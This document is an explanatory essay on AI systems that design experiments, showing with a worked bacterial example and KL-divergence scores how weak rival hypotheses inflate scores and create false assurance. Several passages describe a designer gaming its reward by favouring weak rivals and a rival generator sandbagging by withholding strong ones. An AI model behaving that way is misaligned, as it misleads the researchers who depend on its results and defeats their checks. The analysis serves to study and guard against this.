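# Weak rival hypotheses and false assurance in AI-designed experiments

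## Experiment designers, rival generators and tests that look decisive

An AI system that designs experiments takes a hypothesis and chooses which test to run on it next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a system that predates chatbots: Adam, a robot scientist of the 2000s that studied yeast genetics. Adam represented competing hypotheses as statements in logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. Large language models can now attempt the same job in ordinary English, and research groups have begun to train them for it by rewarding informative questions.

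An *experiment designer* is a model that chooses which experiment to run to test a hypothesis. One natural way to train it is to reward experiments that distinguish the hypothesis from rival explanations. The designer can earn that reward by finding a sharp experiment, but also by using rivals so weak that almost any experiment would rule them out. To guard against this, developers can add a second model, the *rival generator*, which proposes other explanations that the experiment must rule out. If the generator proposes poor ones, the experiments look decisive even though the hypothesis hasn't been tested against a serious rival. People who read the results then have *false assurance*, which is more confidence in the hypothesis than the evidence supports, because nobody listed the explanations that could have defeated it.

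### Why reward separation

Support for a hypothesis is easy to produce. In a small demonstration in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) had two AI agents analyze the same American health survey. The first was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the second was told to find no such link. Both had to keep to choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent reported a small but statistically significant association, 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D. The second reported an effect of practically zero, with a p-value of 0.855. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first estimate, converted to the same units, falls just inside the second agent's confidence interval. Still, a reader who saw only one analysis would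 come away with the conclusion that its agent had been told to find.

The classic remedy is to require that a test be able to rule out at least one hypothesis. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, told scientists to write down several alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it cleanly and repeat the procedure on whatever survived. He credited this habit with the fast progress of molecular biology and high-energy physics, and suggested asking anyone who describes an experiment, "what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?" A later assessment, *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, records a following that ran from ecology to psychology, along with severe criticism of Platt's history and philosophy of science. Platt himself stated a limit that is more pressing for machines, which is that his scheme reminds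 scientists to invent alternatives but doesn't tell them how.

Platt's advice can be turned into a reward for a machine by using a *discrimination score*, which measures how far an experiment should, on average, favour the hypothesis over its closest listed rival. The score is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predictions differ. Expected information gain, a related score already in wide use, measures how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which of several candidates is true. The system in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) by default picks experiments for the information they should yield about which candidate model is right. The system in *ATLAS* (2026) keeps several models that are plausible given the data so far and looks for experiments where their predictions differ. Computing any of these scores requires a list of candidates.

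### An enzyme or a shortage of iron

Suppose a compound appears to kill bacteria, and the hypothesis is that it blocks an enzyme they depend on. One rival explanation is that the compound has no effect and the bacteria died of something else. Another is that the compound binds iron, which could starve the bacteria of a nutrient they need without blocking the enzyme.

The designer can choose between two experiments. Experiment 1 applies the compound alone, and experiment 2 applies it with added iron. The table gives the prior of each explanation (its probability before either experiment) and the chance that the bacteria die in each experiment if that explanation is true. The numbers are illustrative. The priors add up to one, so the example assumes that no fourth explanation exists, which a working scientist could not assume.

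| Explanation | Role | Prior | Chance of killing, experiment 1 (compound) | Chance of killing, experiment 2 (compound and iron) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compound blocks an enzyme | Hypothesis | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The compound has no effect | Weak rival | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The compound binds iron the bacteria need | Strong rival | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

A *weak rival* is an explanation that the obvious experiment easily rules out. Here the obvious experiment is experiment 1, which most people would try first. If the bacteria die, it is very unlikely that the compound does nothing. A *strong rival* fits all the data so far about as well as the hypothesis does, and the obvious experiment does not rule it out. Iron binding is a strong rival because the compound alone would kill the bacteria just as often if it starved them of iron as if it blocked the enzyme. Only adding iron distinguishes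 the two explanations, because it rescues starved bacteria but makes little difference to those with a blocked enzyme.

The strength of a rival hypothesis depends on the data in hand and on the experiment that people would run by default, so "no effect" is not a weak rival everywhere. It is a strong one in a trial that simply gives people a cold remedy and waits, since most people get over a cold anyway. A weak rival becomes a *strawman* when someone offers it as the best alternative available.

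### How weak rivals earn the reward

If a designer's only rival hypothesis is "no effect", Experiment 1 looks excellent, because the main hypothesis and its rival predict nearly opposite results. The designer gets a high score, the bacteria die, and the designer can truthfully report that the experiment excluded every listed alternative. Neither explanation gives the designer a reason to use the iron.

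This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever behaviour came before a high score. A designer that writes its own list of rival hypotheses can raise its score by improving the experiment or by letting the rivals get weaker, and writing a weak list takes less work than designing a good experiment.

An experiment with the game Twenty Questions gives direct evidence that the reward depends on the list of candidates. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to ask informative questions, using expected information gain over a fixed list as the reward. In one variant the list held 100 mammals, although the prompt told the model to guess an animal of any kind. "Is it a mammal?" is a strong question when the answer could be any animal, but it earned a reward of roughly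 zero because every animal on the list was a mammal. The trained model did worse on animals that were not mammals than it had before training, and worse even on mammals than a model trained with a mixed list of 100 animals. Here the gap in the list made a good question look worthless, while in the bacterial example the same mechanism makes an uninformative experiment look excellent. Kriz and colleagues note that their reward is exact for the candidates on the list but not necessarily for the full range of hypotheses that matter.

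The designer came closer to writing its own list in the system that Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) describe in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. The model that asks the questions also proposes the candidate objects used to compute the reward, and it estimates what the answer to its question would be for each one. Two safeguards constrain the list. The system discards candidates that contradict the answers so far, and the model receives a separate reward for naming the hidden object, which is given at the start to another model acting as referee. The second safeguard is unavailable in research on a new compound, because no referee has the answer.

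Kriz and colleagues compared their method with a version of this one that left out the reward for naming the object. Theirs did better on animals, plants and countries and about equally well on celebrities. They attribute the improvement partly to getting candidates and likelihoods from an outside source. But their model had also learned to reason before asking, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that source. Even so, they argue persuasively that an outside source can supply hypotheses that the model in training would be unlikely to think of.

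### Bringing in a second model

Someone can write the list in advance for a game about animals, but nobody can for a new compound. The outside source therefore has to invent explanations on demand, which is the reason to use a rival generator. Its developers could reward it for rivals that fit the existing data and that the proposed experiment would fail to exclude, which sets its reward against the designer's. Given experiment 1, a competent generator would propose iron binding. The designer could then keep its score only by finding an experiment like the one with added iron.

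Fa and Culjak recommend something similar, but with a single agent that both produces an analysis and criticises it, by proposing alternative explanations and running checks that would overturn the conclusion if it were an artefact. This takes little extra work and is probably better than no criticism. But the agent's criticism would have the same gaps as its analysis, and a designer rewarded for separating hypotheses would also be choosing the rivals its experiment has to separate.

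Working systems already use separate agents to propose and criticise hypotheses. The best known is Google's AI co-scientist, which suggests biomedical hypotheses and plans for testing them. In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe a Generation agent that reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, and a Reflection agent that reviews them as a scientific referee would. One of the Reflection agent's reviews breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and checks each separately. Another checks whether the hypothesis explains earlier findings better than existing explanations do. This is the closest the system comes to looking for strong rivals, and it often produces no important finding. A Ranking agent then compares hypotheses in simulated debates and gives each a chess-style rating. Nature published a paper on the system in May 2026, and Google DeepMind (2026)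 still describes it as a set of agents that generate, review and rank hypotheses. According to Nature Asia, its developers stress that a scientist always stays in the loop.

Unlike the arrangement at issue, the co-scientist does not train its agents as it runs. It collects recurring criticisms and adds them to each agent's prompt for the next round. Its tournament favours hypotheses that are novel, correct and testable, but a hypothesis can be testable even if the proposed test would not rule out any strong rival. Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against a set of hard multiple-choice science questions and found that higher-rated answers were right more often. Open research problems, however, lack the known answer and short list of rivals that those questions have.

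None of the systems described here trains a designer on how well its experiments separate its hypothesis from rivals that a second model supplies. Rewards for informative experiments, outside lists of candidates, and agents that criticise other agents' hypotheses all exist, but evidence about combining them has to come from related systems.

Every agent in the co-scientist built by Gottweis and colleagues runs on Gemini 2.0. The proposer and critic therefore start out equally able, although they may well miss the same things. Gottweis and colleagues describe the framework as portable to other models or combinations of models, so this equality isn't guaranteed. A laboratory might well use its newest model to design experiments and an older or cheaper one to question them.

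The generator is then the weaker of the two, and the original problem returns in a less visible form. A weaker model can be good at listing the obvious rivals, but those it misses will tend to be the subtle ones that the designer most needs to address. Training could make this worse, because a designer that is rewarded whenever the generator misses a strong rival may drift towards experiments where such misses are common. The laboratory can still say, accurately, that a second model looked for alternatives and that the experiment excluded everything it found.

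### Three causes of a weak list

Suppose the generator is shown the bacterial hypothesis and returns a well-written paragraph proposing that the compound has no effect. This could have happened in three quite different ways.

The generator may be unable to produce the strong rival, however the request is worded. It may lack the chemical knowledge needed to connect the compound with iron, or it may have the relevant facts but be unable to combine them.

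The model may be able to produce a strong rival hypothesis but receive a request that doesn't draw it out. Someone who asks for "an alternative explanation" gets the first one the model produces, while someone who asks what the compound might be removing from the bacteria's surroundings might get iron straight away. *Elicitation* is any method of getting a model to perform at its true level, such as better prompts, repeated sampling, tools or further training. The people who run the system are responsible for a failure of elicitation, even though it looks like a failure of the model.

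Or the generator may be *sandbagging*, performing below its true ability while appearing to try. In that case, it could produce the iron explanation but leaves it out. Training might have created this tendency by accident, for instance if the generator's reward rose when the designer's hypotheses survived.

The paragraph about "no effect" can be the same, word for word, in all three cases. It doesn't show what else the generator could have written. If each cause was equally likely to produce that paragraph, even a close reading gives no reason to favour one cause over another. Polished writing isn't evidence of a strong rival either, since a fluent model can defend a weak one at length. A weak rival can also have an innocent explanation, because even a perfect generator would return nothing better if no strong rival existed.

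To tell the causes apart, investigators have to intervene by changing the prompt, drawing many more samples, training the generator further or testing it on problems where they already know a strong rival. This is worth doing because the fix for one cause can make another worse. If the generator lacks ability, the laboratory needs a stronger model. If the problem is elicitation, the laboratory can keep its current model and use better prompts or more attempts. If the generator is sandbagging, or deliberately withholding strong rivals, a stronger model of the same kind could be better at hiding what it leaves out.

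## What a missing rival does to the score and the choice of experiment

Leaving a strong rival off the list can make an experiment's discrimination score too high, but never too low. The error varies between experiments, so it can also change which one the designer runs. Both effects follow from the definition of the score.

### From divergence to score

An experiment separates two explanations to the extent that they assign different probabilities to its results. Kullback-Leibler divergence expresses that difference as a single number. For a hypothesis H, a rival R and an experiment with possible results y, the formula is

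KL(H‖R) = Σ P(y|H) × ln[P(y|H) / P(y|R)]

where the sum runs over every possible result. The logarithm measures how far result y shifts the odds towards H and away from R. Multiplying it by P(y|H) and adding up gives the average shift if H is true. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, read the quantity in the same way, as the expected growth in the evidence for a true hypothesis over a false one. The divergence is zero if H and R make identical predictions and positive otherwise. With a natural logarithm its unit is the nat. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and 2.65 nats multiply them by about 14.

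The discrimination score of an experiment e is the smallest of these divergences over the list of rivals, L:

score(e, L) = minimum, over every R in L, of KL(H‖R) in experiment e

The designer then chooses the experiment with the highest score. Because the score is a minimum, an experiment's strength against one rival can't make up for its failure against another. Meeter and colleagues argue that this makes sense because a scientist has to reject all of a hypothesis's competitors to accept it, and an experiment that is good for rejecting one may be poor for rejecting another.

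### Earlier versions of the score

Statisticians were using divergence to choose experiments decades before language models existed. *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) addresses research where theory suggests several possible mechanisms, and so several mathematical models. Its criterion weights the divergence between each pair of models, taken in both directions, by the product of the two models' current probabilities.

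Meeter and colleagues compared Box and Hill's criterion with an older method by the statistician Herman Chernoff. Chernoff's method assumes that the currently most likely hypothesis is true and picks the experiment, or random mixture of experiments, that gives the largest divergence from the closest rival, so it essentially maximizes the discrimination score. In one simulation of finding the odd coin among three, Chernoff's method needed 201 tosses on average, Box and Hill's needed 140, and a modified version of Chernoff's needed 115. The modified version aimed each toss at the strongest rival by always tossing the coin that was currently the leading alternative.

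No method picked the wrong coin in the seven hundred runs that Meeter and colleagues tabulated for this version of the problem, but the right answer was on the list in every run. Sidik (1972) explicitly assumes in *Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments* that exactly one of the listed models is true.

In 1975 Atkinson and Fedorov introduced *T-optimality*, which applies the same idea to fitted curves. Braess and Dette (2013), in *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models*, give the version for several rivals. The experimenter fixes the curve under test, η₁, and chooses a design ξ, meaning the settings x at which to measure and the share of measurements at each. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

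T(ξ) = minimum over rivals j, and over their parameters θⱼ, of ∫ [η₁(x) − ηⱼ(x, θⱼ)]² dξ(x)

T-optimality fits each rival curve to η₁ as closely as its parameters allow, then scores the design by the gap that remains between η₁ and the closest rival. If measurement errors are normally distributed with variance σ², the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two predictions is their squared difference divided by 2σ², so T-optimality and the discrimination score rank designs identically. Harman and Müller (2017) report in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination* that López-Fidalgo and colleagues replaced the squared difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence in 2007 to cover other kinds of error. The bacterial example needs this general form because its only possible results are that the bacteria die or survive.

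Braess and Dette list four curves for how a patient's response might depend on the dose of a drug. With their parameter values, three of the curves (a straight line, a curve that levels off and an S-shaped curve) all predict a response of about 60 at dose 0 and 340 at dose 500. At dose 150 they predict 144, 312 and 195 respectively. A trial that tests only the two extreme doses can't distinguish these three, however many patients it enrols. It should easily exclude the fourth curve, a quadratic, if that curve's parameters are fixed at values that predict 216 at dose 500. If the parameters are free, the quadratic can match the other three curves at both doses.

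The same applies to a rival generator. If it proposes that the compound binds iron, but too weakly to kill many bacteria, the rival is weak even though it names the same mechanism as the strong one.

Fedorov and Khaborov (1984) observe in *Duality of Optimal Designs for Model Discriminating and Parameter Estimation Problems* that experimenters very often compare a curve with the hypothesis of no effect, and that this simplifies the mathematics. The weakest rival in the bacterial example is therefore also the easiest to calculate with.

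T-optimality treats the model under test as true and its parameters as known. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) explains that the best design can change a good deal if those parameters are wrong. Even a complete list of rivals would not correct a mistake about what the hypothesis itself predicts.

### Why a partial list can only raise the score

Let R be the full set of rivals and let G be the ones that the generator proposed, so that every member of G also belongs to R. Then for every experiment e,

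score(e, G) ≥ score(e, R)

The score over G is never lower than the score over R, because the rival in G closest to the hypothesis is also in R. The minimum over R is therefore at most that rival's divergence, and it may be lower because R may contain a closer rival. The two scores are equal only if G includes a rival as close as any in the full set.

A generator therefore only has to find the closest rival for each experiment under consideration, not every rival. The length of its list is a poor guide to whether it has done so, because fifty variations on "no effect" give the same score as one, while adding a single rival about iron can lower the score to zero.

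The inequality also limits how much the designer can lose by choosing the wrong experiment. Suppose it picks e, which has the highest short-list score, but e* has the highest true score. The true score of e* is no higher than its short-list score, which is no higher than the short-list score of e. The loss in true score is therefore at most the amount by which the short list overstated e's score. This limit has little practical use, because nobody can calculate the overstatement without knowing the missing rival.

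The "full set" needs a limit, or the true score would always be zero. Anyone can invent a rival that predicts the same results as the hypothesis in every possible experiment, for instance by adding an undetectable extra cause. Rewarding a generator for lowering the score would encourage such rivals. A sensible rule would count only explanations that are reasonably plausible and that predict a different result from the hypothesis in at least one experiment the laboratory could run. Somebody has to judge plausibility separately, because the score doesn't use probabilities. Iron binding would reduce the score of experiment 1 to zero even if its prior probability were one in a thousand.

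### The two experiments scored

In the bacterial example, experiment 1 applies the compound alone and experiment 2 adds iron. Suppose first that the generator lists only "no effect". In experiment 1, the bacteria die with probability 0.95 under the hypothesis and 0.05 under the rival, so the score is

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65 nats

In experiment 2 those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, and the score is

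0.90 × ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.95) = 2.38 nats

The designer picks experiment 1. But iron binding also predicts death with probability 0.95 in experiment 1, so its divergence from the hypothesis is zero, and so is the experiment's true score. In experiment 2, iron binding predicts death with probability only 0.10, which gives

0.90 × ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.90) = 1.76 nats

The 1.76 nats is lower than the 2.38 nats for "no effect", so it becomes the score of experiment 2. With both rivals on the list, experiment 2 has the higher score, 1.76 to 0.

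The table below also shows the expected information gain and the belief in the hypothesis after the bacteria die. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) defines expected information gain as the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

| | Experiment 1, weak rival only | Experiment 1, both rivals | Experiment 2, weak rival only | Experiment 2, both rivals |
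|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination score (nats) | 2.65 | 0 | 2.38 | 1.76 |
| Expected information gain (nats) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Belief in the hypothesis after a kill | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Adding iron binding to the list also moves experiment 2 ahead of experiment 1 on expected information gain, but only by 0.38 to 0.34. The measure counts information about whether the compound does anything, so experiment 1 scores nearly as high even though it can't separate the two serious explanations. Box and Hill's criterion shares this tendency because it is an upper bound on expected information gain. Meeter and colleagues warn that the criterion can favour experiments that are highly informative about hypotheses earlier data have nearly ruled out.

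The subset inequality doesn't hold for expected information gain, which can rise or fall when a rival is missing from the list. If the list has only one explanation, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so every experiment scores zero and adding a rival can only raise the score. In the Twenty Questions experiment by Kriz and colleagues, the list held only mammals, and the missing rivals lowered the expected information gain. The discrimination score, by contrast, never falls when a rival is missing.

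During training, a designer rewarded by the score receives 2.65 with the weak generator and at most 1.76 with the better one, even though the better generator leads it to the more useful experiment. This gives the designer an incentive to seek weak rivals, which it may be able to do by stating its hypothesis vaguely or favouring topics the generator covers poorly. The people running the system could also be misled, because upgrading the generator would look like a fall in the designer's performance. They could instead reward the designer for how close it comes to the best score available on the same list. That would remove the reward for a weak generator, but a designer whose only rival hypothesis is "no effect" would still choose experiment 1.

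### What the reader of the result comes to believe

The score describes an experiment before anyone runs it, but false assurance appears afterwards, when someone updates their belief in the hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's prior by the probability of the result under that explanation, then rescales the products to add up to one.

Suppose the bacteria die in experiment 1. With all three explanations on the list, the products are 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for the enzyme, 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for no effect and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for iron. Belief in the enzyme hypothesis rises from 0.40 to 0.38/0.77, or 0.49, entirely because the result nearly rules out "no effect". If iron binding is missing from the list, the same result puts belief in the enzyme hypothesis at 0.38/0.39, or 0.97.

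If the bacteria die in experiment 2, the three products are 0.36, 0.01 and 0.04, and belief in the enzyme hypothesis is 0.36/0.41, or 0.88. This is lower than the 0.97 that the short list gave after experiment 1, but experiment 2 has tested the hypothesis against the strong rival. Leaving out iron binding would raise the figure to 0.97, an overstatement of about 0.10, compared with 0.48 after experiment 1. A good experiment therefore partly protects readers even when the list is incomplete, but an incomplete list makes the designer less likely to choose that experiment.

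### A policy that never runs the revealing experiment

Changing the reward to expected information gain doesn't solve the problem. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this using a case with only two experiments. A theory with one unknown number, θ, predicts that the results of the first experiment will be normally distributed around θ and those of the second around zero, both with variance σ². The theory is right about the first experiment, but the results of the second are actually distributed around a nonzero value, Δ, which the theory doesn't predict for any value of θ.

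Now suppose that a policy always runs the experiment expected to yield the most information about θ. If v is the variance that remains in its beliefs about θ, the first experiment is worth

½ ln(1 + v/σ²)

nats. Each run reduces v but never brings it to zero, so the first experiment is always worth something. The second is worth exactly nothing, because according to the theory its results have no connection with θ. The policy runs the first experiment every time and never sees the result that would refute the theory. If the initial variance equals σ², the first run is worth 0.35 nats, the tenth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.005. Even that last sliver beats zero.

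Ma and colleagues state the result for a policy that plans one step at a time. Planning further ahead wouldn't help, since every run of the second experiment would still replace one that was informative about θ. A real laboratory would probably try the second experiment sooner or later, out of curiosity or because it was cheap, even though the reward discourages it.

Whether the discrimination score does any better here depends on which rivals are listed. If someone proposes that the second experiment's results centre on Δ, that experiment scores Δ²/2σ² and the first scores zero, so the designer immediately runs the second, which reveals the error. If the only rivals are other values of θ, the first experiment scores higher and the error stays hidden.

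Rainforth and colleagues describe a more familiar case, in which an experimenter assumes that a relationship is a straight line. Expected information gain about the line's coefficients is then always highest at the two ends of the range. Choosing those points is harmless if the relationship is straight. But in the dose example from Braess and Dette, where doses run from 0 to 500, the straight line and two of its rivals agree at exactly those two points.

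Sometimes a single experiment isn't enough to rule out a hypothesis. Suppose the enzyme hypothesis leaves the compound's potency open. If most bacteria survive in experiment 2, a defender of the hypothesis can reply that the compound blocks the enzyme only weakly. That reply fails once experiment 1 has shown that the compound alone kills nearly all the bacteria, because the same potency has to explain both results.

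Ma and colleagues build this requirement into their score by making the current theory use the same parameter values in every experiment. In their two-experiment illustration, the score is 2w(1 − w), where w is the share of runs that go to one of the experiments. The score is zero if all the runs go to one experiment and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are split equally. This illustration appears to use a different pair of experiments from their proof. The formula fits a theory that predicts the same unknown average in both experiments when the true averages differ by 2σ.

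### Whether more data would cure it

Collecting more data exposes a wrong hypothesis only if the experiment can distinguish it from the true explanation. Over n independent runs, the expected evidence for the hypothesis against a rival is n times the divergence between them. In experiment 1, the divergence between the enzyme and iron explanations is zero, so it remains zero however many times the experiment is repeated. If iron binding is missing from the list of rivals, the extra runs make the false assurance worse. After three runs in which the bacteria die, belief in the enzyme hypothesis is 0.9999, compared with 0.50 if iron binding is on the list.

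Human researchers have made the same kind of mistake on their own. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2023) reports that some competing models in cognitive science turned out to be indistinguishable under certain conditions, which researchers recognised only after running many experiments.

More data can help only if some of it comes from experiments in which the missing rival predicts something different. Even then, comparing only the listed explanations isn't enough. Suppose iron binding is the true explanation but nobody has listed it, and the laboratory runs each experiment once. The most likely outcome is that the bacteria die in experiment 1 and survive in experiment 2. If the list contains only the enzyme hypothesis and "no effect", belief in the enzyme hypothesis comes out at 0.80, whereas it would be 0.10 if iron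 binding were also listed.

Repeating both experiments makes this worse. Suppose the laboratory runs each one twenty times and gets the average results that iron binding predicts, 19 kills in experiment 1 and 2 kills in experiment 2. The odds of the enzyme hypothesis against "no effect" are now more than a hundred million to one. Neither explanation is right, but the enzyme hypothesis fits the results better, so it gets nearly all the probability when Bayes' rule is applied to only these two hypotheses.

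The enzyme hypothesis predicts about 18 kills in the twenty runs of experiment 2, but there were only 2. Someone who checked that prediction directly would see that the hypothesis had failed, even without knowing what to put in its place. If they then added iron binding to the list of hypotheses, the same forty results would favour it over the enzyme hypothesis by nearly two quadrillion to one. Forty runs of experiment 1 would not have favoured either explanation over the other.

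## How much it means that no strong rival was found

Nobody can calculate how much a missing rival has inflated a score without knowing what the rival is. But a laboratory does have the record of a search in which the generator looked for strong rivals and returned none. There may be none to find, or the generator may be bad at finding them. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about the same ambiguity in searches by human scientists, and much of the argument depends on two numbers.

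### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often accept an explanation because it is better than the available alternatives, a practice that philosophers call *inference to the best explanation*. In *Laws and Symmetry*, Bas van Fraassen (1989) objected that this practice can only select among hypotheses that somebody has already proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". He accepted ranking those hypotheses by the evidence. But believing the top-ranked one also requires assuming that the truth is more likely to be among them than not, and the ranking gives no reason to assume this.

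Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and the cheese disappears. The listed explanations are an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these but is still very improbable, and the likely explanation, a mouse, is not on the list.

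Van Fraassen anticipated the reply that people have a natural gift for hitting on the right range of hypotheses. He answered that evolution selected for past survival, which doesn't guarantee success with new theories. Such a gift might be more plausible in a language model trained on a large scientific literature, but someone would have to measure it. Another reply is that scientists have to choose from the hypotheses they have. Van Fraassen agreed that circumstances can force people to act on the best available option, but denied that they can force people to believe in it. A walker stranded in the mountains may jump a crevasse because staying put is just as deadly, without thinking that she will probably get across. A laboratory can likewise spend next year's budget on the enzyme hypothesis while doubting that it is true.

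Dellsén finds the later defences inadequate. Peter Lipton argued that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless their background theories were roughly true, which would mean that they are also good at coming up with true theories. Dellsén replies that this confuses ranking theories by the evidence with ranking them by closeness to the truth. Geologists once had good evidence for preferring fixed continents to continental drift, even though continental drift was closer to the truth. Jonah Schupbach argued that a rule of inference isn't to blame for the hypotheses people apply it to. For an AI system, this correctly places the fault in the generator's list, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether the conclusion is probably true.

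A more promising response is to change the rule. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the inference only to someone who already has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. A laboratory whose generator produced only "no effect" as a rival would not qualify. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, points out that the objection needs the premise that the truth is always more likely to lie off the list than on it. "Always" looks too strong. How often the truth lies off the list is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by field.

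### Unconceived alternatives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* summarizes Kyle Stanford's historical argument from his 2006 book, *Exceeding Our Grasp*. As mechanics moved from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and on to today's theories, the evidence at each stage also supported the later theory, which nobody had yet thought of. Stanford claims that this has happened in virtually every scientific field, and that today's best theories therefore probably have *unconceived alternatives*, serious rivals that fit the present evidence equally well.

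Stanford's detailed cases come from the study of heredity. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises one of them. Darwin thought that parents' features directly cause the similar features of their offspring. According to Stanford, he never thought of the rival hypothesis that a common cause, the genetic material, might produce both.

In 1993, Philip Kitcher addressed the worry that a theory might have undiscovered rivals that make exactly the same predictions. He answered "give us a rival explanation", after which scientists can decide whether it is serious enough to worry about. That is a sensible attitude to a theory that many able people have tried to replace. But it would be a perverse policy for a laboratory that relies on a system to generate rival hypotheses, because the worse the system was at finding rivals, the less reason the laboratory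 would have to doubt its own hypothesis.

Stanford's critics, including Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, object that his cases concern a few individuals over about 25 years. A larger community with more time might find what Darwin missed, and it did. Ruhmkorff argues that even if individual scientists are poor at detecting rivals, it doesn't follow that undetected rivals exist, just as people's failure to notice tigers doesn't show that there are probably always tigers around. Stanford's sample is also biased because he examined theories that scientists later replaced, so he was almost bound to find overlooked rivals. If serious rivals are scarce, past failures are mildly encouraging, because they leave fewer ways to be wrong.

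Ruhmkorff concedes that defenders of current theories haven't shown that serious rivals are unlikely either. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) argues that the strength of Stanford's argument varies from case to case, and *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus, 2009) holds that it supports doubt about some theories but not all. That seems right. A laboratory can't infer from the history of physics how likely it is that its enzyme hypothesis has an unlisted rival, but it can use Ruhmkorff's distinction between how often rivals exist and how often searchers find them.

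### When a failed search counts as evidence

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) put both quantities into a single model in *The No Alternatives Argument*. They had in mind theories such as string theory, which physicists trust although no present-day experiment can test its characteristic predictions. Physicists trust it partly because they have looked hard for an alternative and not found one. Dawid and colleagues asked whether such a failure can be evidence for a theory.

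In Dawid and colleagues' model, the number of alternatives to a hypothesis is unknown. An alternative must fit the existing data, meet the field's theoretical constraints, and make different predictions from the hypothesis about future experiments. The two main assumptions are that, as the number of alternatives rises, scientists are less likely to have already picked an adequate theory and a search for alternatives is less likely to fail. (More exactly, neither probability ever rises with the number of alternatives, and both fall between at least one pair of possible numbers.) A failed search therefore makes a small number of alternatives more probable, which in turn makes the hypothesis more likely to be adequate. Dawid and colleagues prove that a failed search always raises the probability that the hypothesis is adequate, unless someone is already certain how many alternatives there are.

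The proof leaves open how much the probability rises. A simpler version of the model, which asks only whether any strong rival exists, gives a number. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a strong rival exists. Let d be the *detection probability*, the chance that the generator proposes a strong rival if there is one. The generator can come back with nothing in two ways:

- A strong rival exists and the generator misses it, with probability p(1 − d).
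- No strong rival exists, with probability 1 − p.

The two probabilities add up to 1 − pd. Dividing the probability of a miss by this total gives

P(a strong rival exists, given that none was found) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the result is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, so the search has barely changed the probability. If d is 0.9, the result is 0.05/0.55, or 0.09. A failed search multiplies the odds that a strong rival exists by 1 − d, so the odds fall by a fifth when d is 0.2 and by nine tenths when d is 0.9.

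The starting probability matters too. Van Fraassen assumed that many unformulated theories explain the evidence at least as well as the best current one. Someone who agrees might set p at 0.99, and then even a d of 0.9 leaves a 0.91 chance that a strong rival exists. Tushar Menon similarly objects that the no alternatives argument carries weight only if the priors are contrived. A reply, *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, maintains that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the priors on the record of similar theories. A laboratory could count how many of its earlier hypotheses turned out to have strong rivals, but the count would miss any rivals not yet discovered.

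Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, thinks the proof begs the question against empiricists, since it can persuade only people who already accept that something other than observation can confirm a theory. This objection matters a good deal for string theory, but less for a compound that kills bacteria, where researchers search for rivals before an experiment, not instead of one.

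### What the silence reveals about the searcher

Laboratories rarely know d, and a failed search is also evidence about d. Dawid and colleagues include a variable for how hard the problem is relative to the searchers' ability and resources. They show that finding no rival makes it more probable that the problem was too hard for the searchers, and warn that the failed search can support this conclusion more than it supports the hypothesis.

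Suppose, for example, that a laboratory thinks its generator is equally likely to have a d of 0.2 or 0.9, and that a strong rival exists with probability 0.5. Suppose also that its hypothesis about the bacteria is certainly right if no strong rival exists and has an even chance if one does. If the generator finds no strong rival, the laboratory's belief that d is 0.2 rises from 0.50 to 0.62, a larger change than in its belief in the hypothesis, which rises from 0.75 to 0.84.

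The calculation assumes, as Dawid and colleagues do, that whether a rival exists is independent of how hard the problem is. That is doubtful, because a messy biological problem may well have more possible explanations, each harder to find. Herzberg (2014) points out this assumption in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* and proves a more general version of the theorem.

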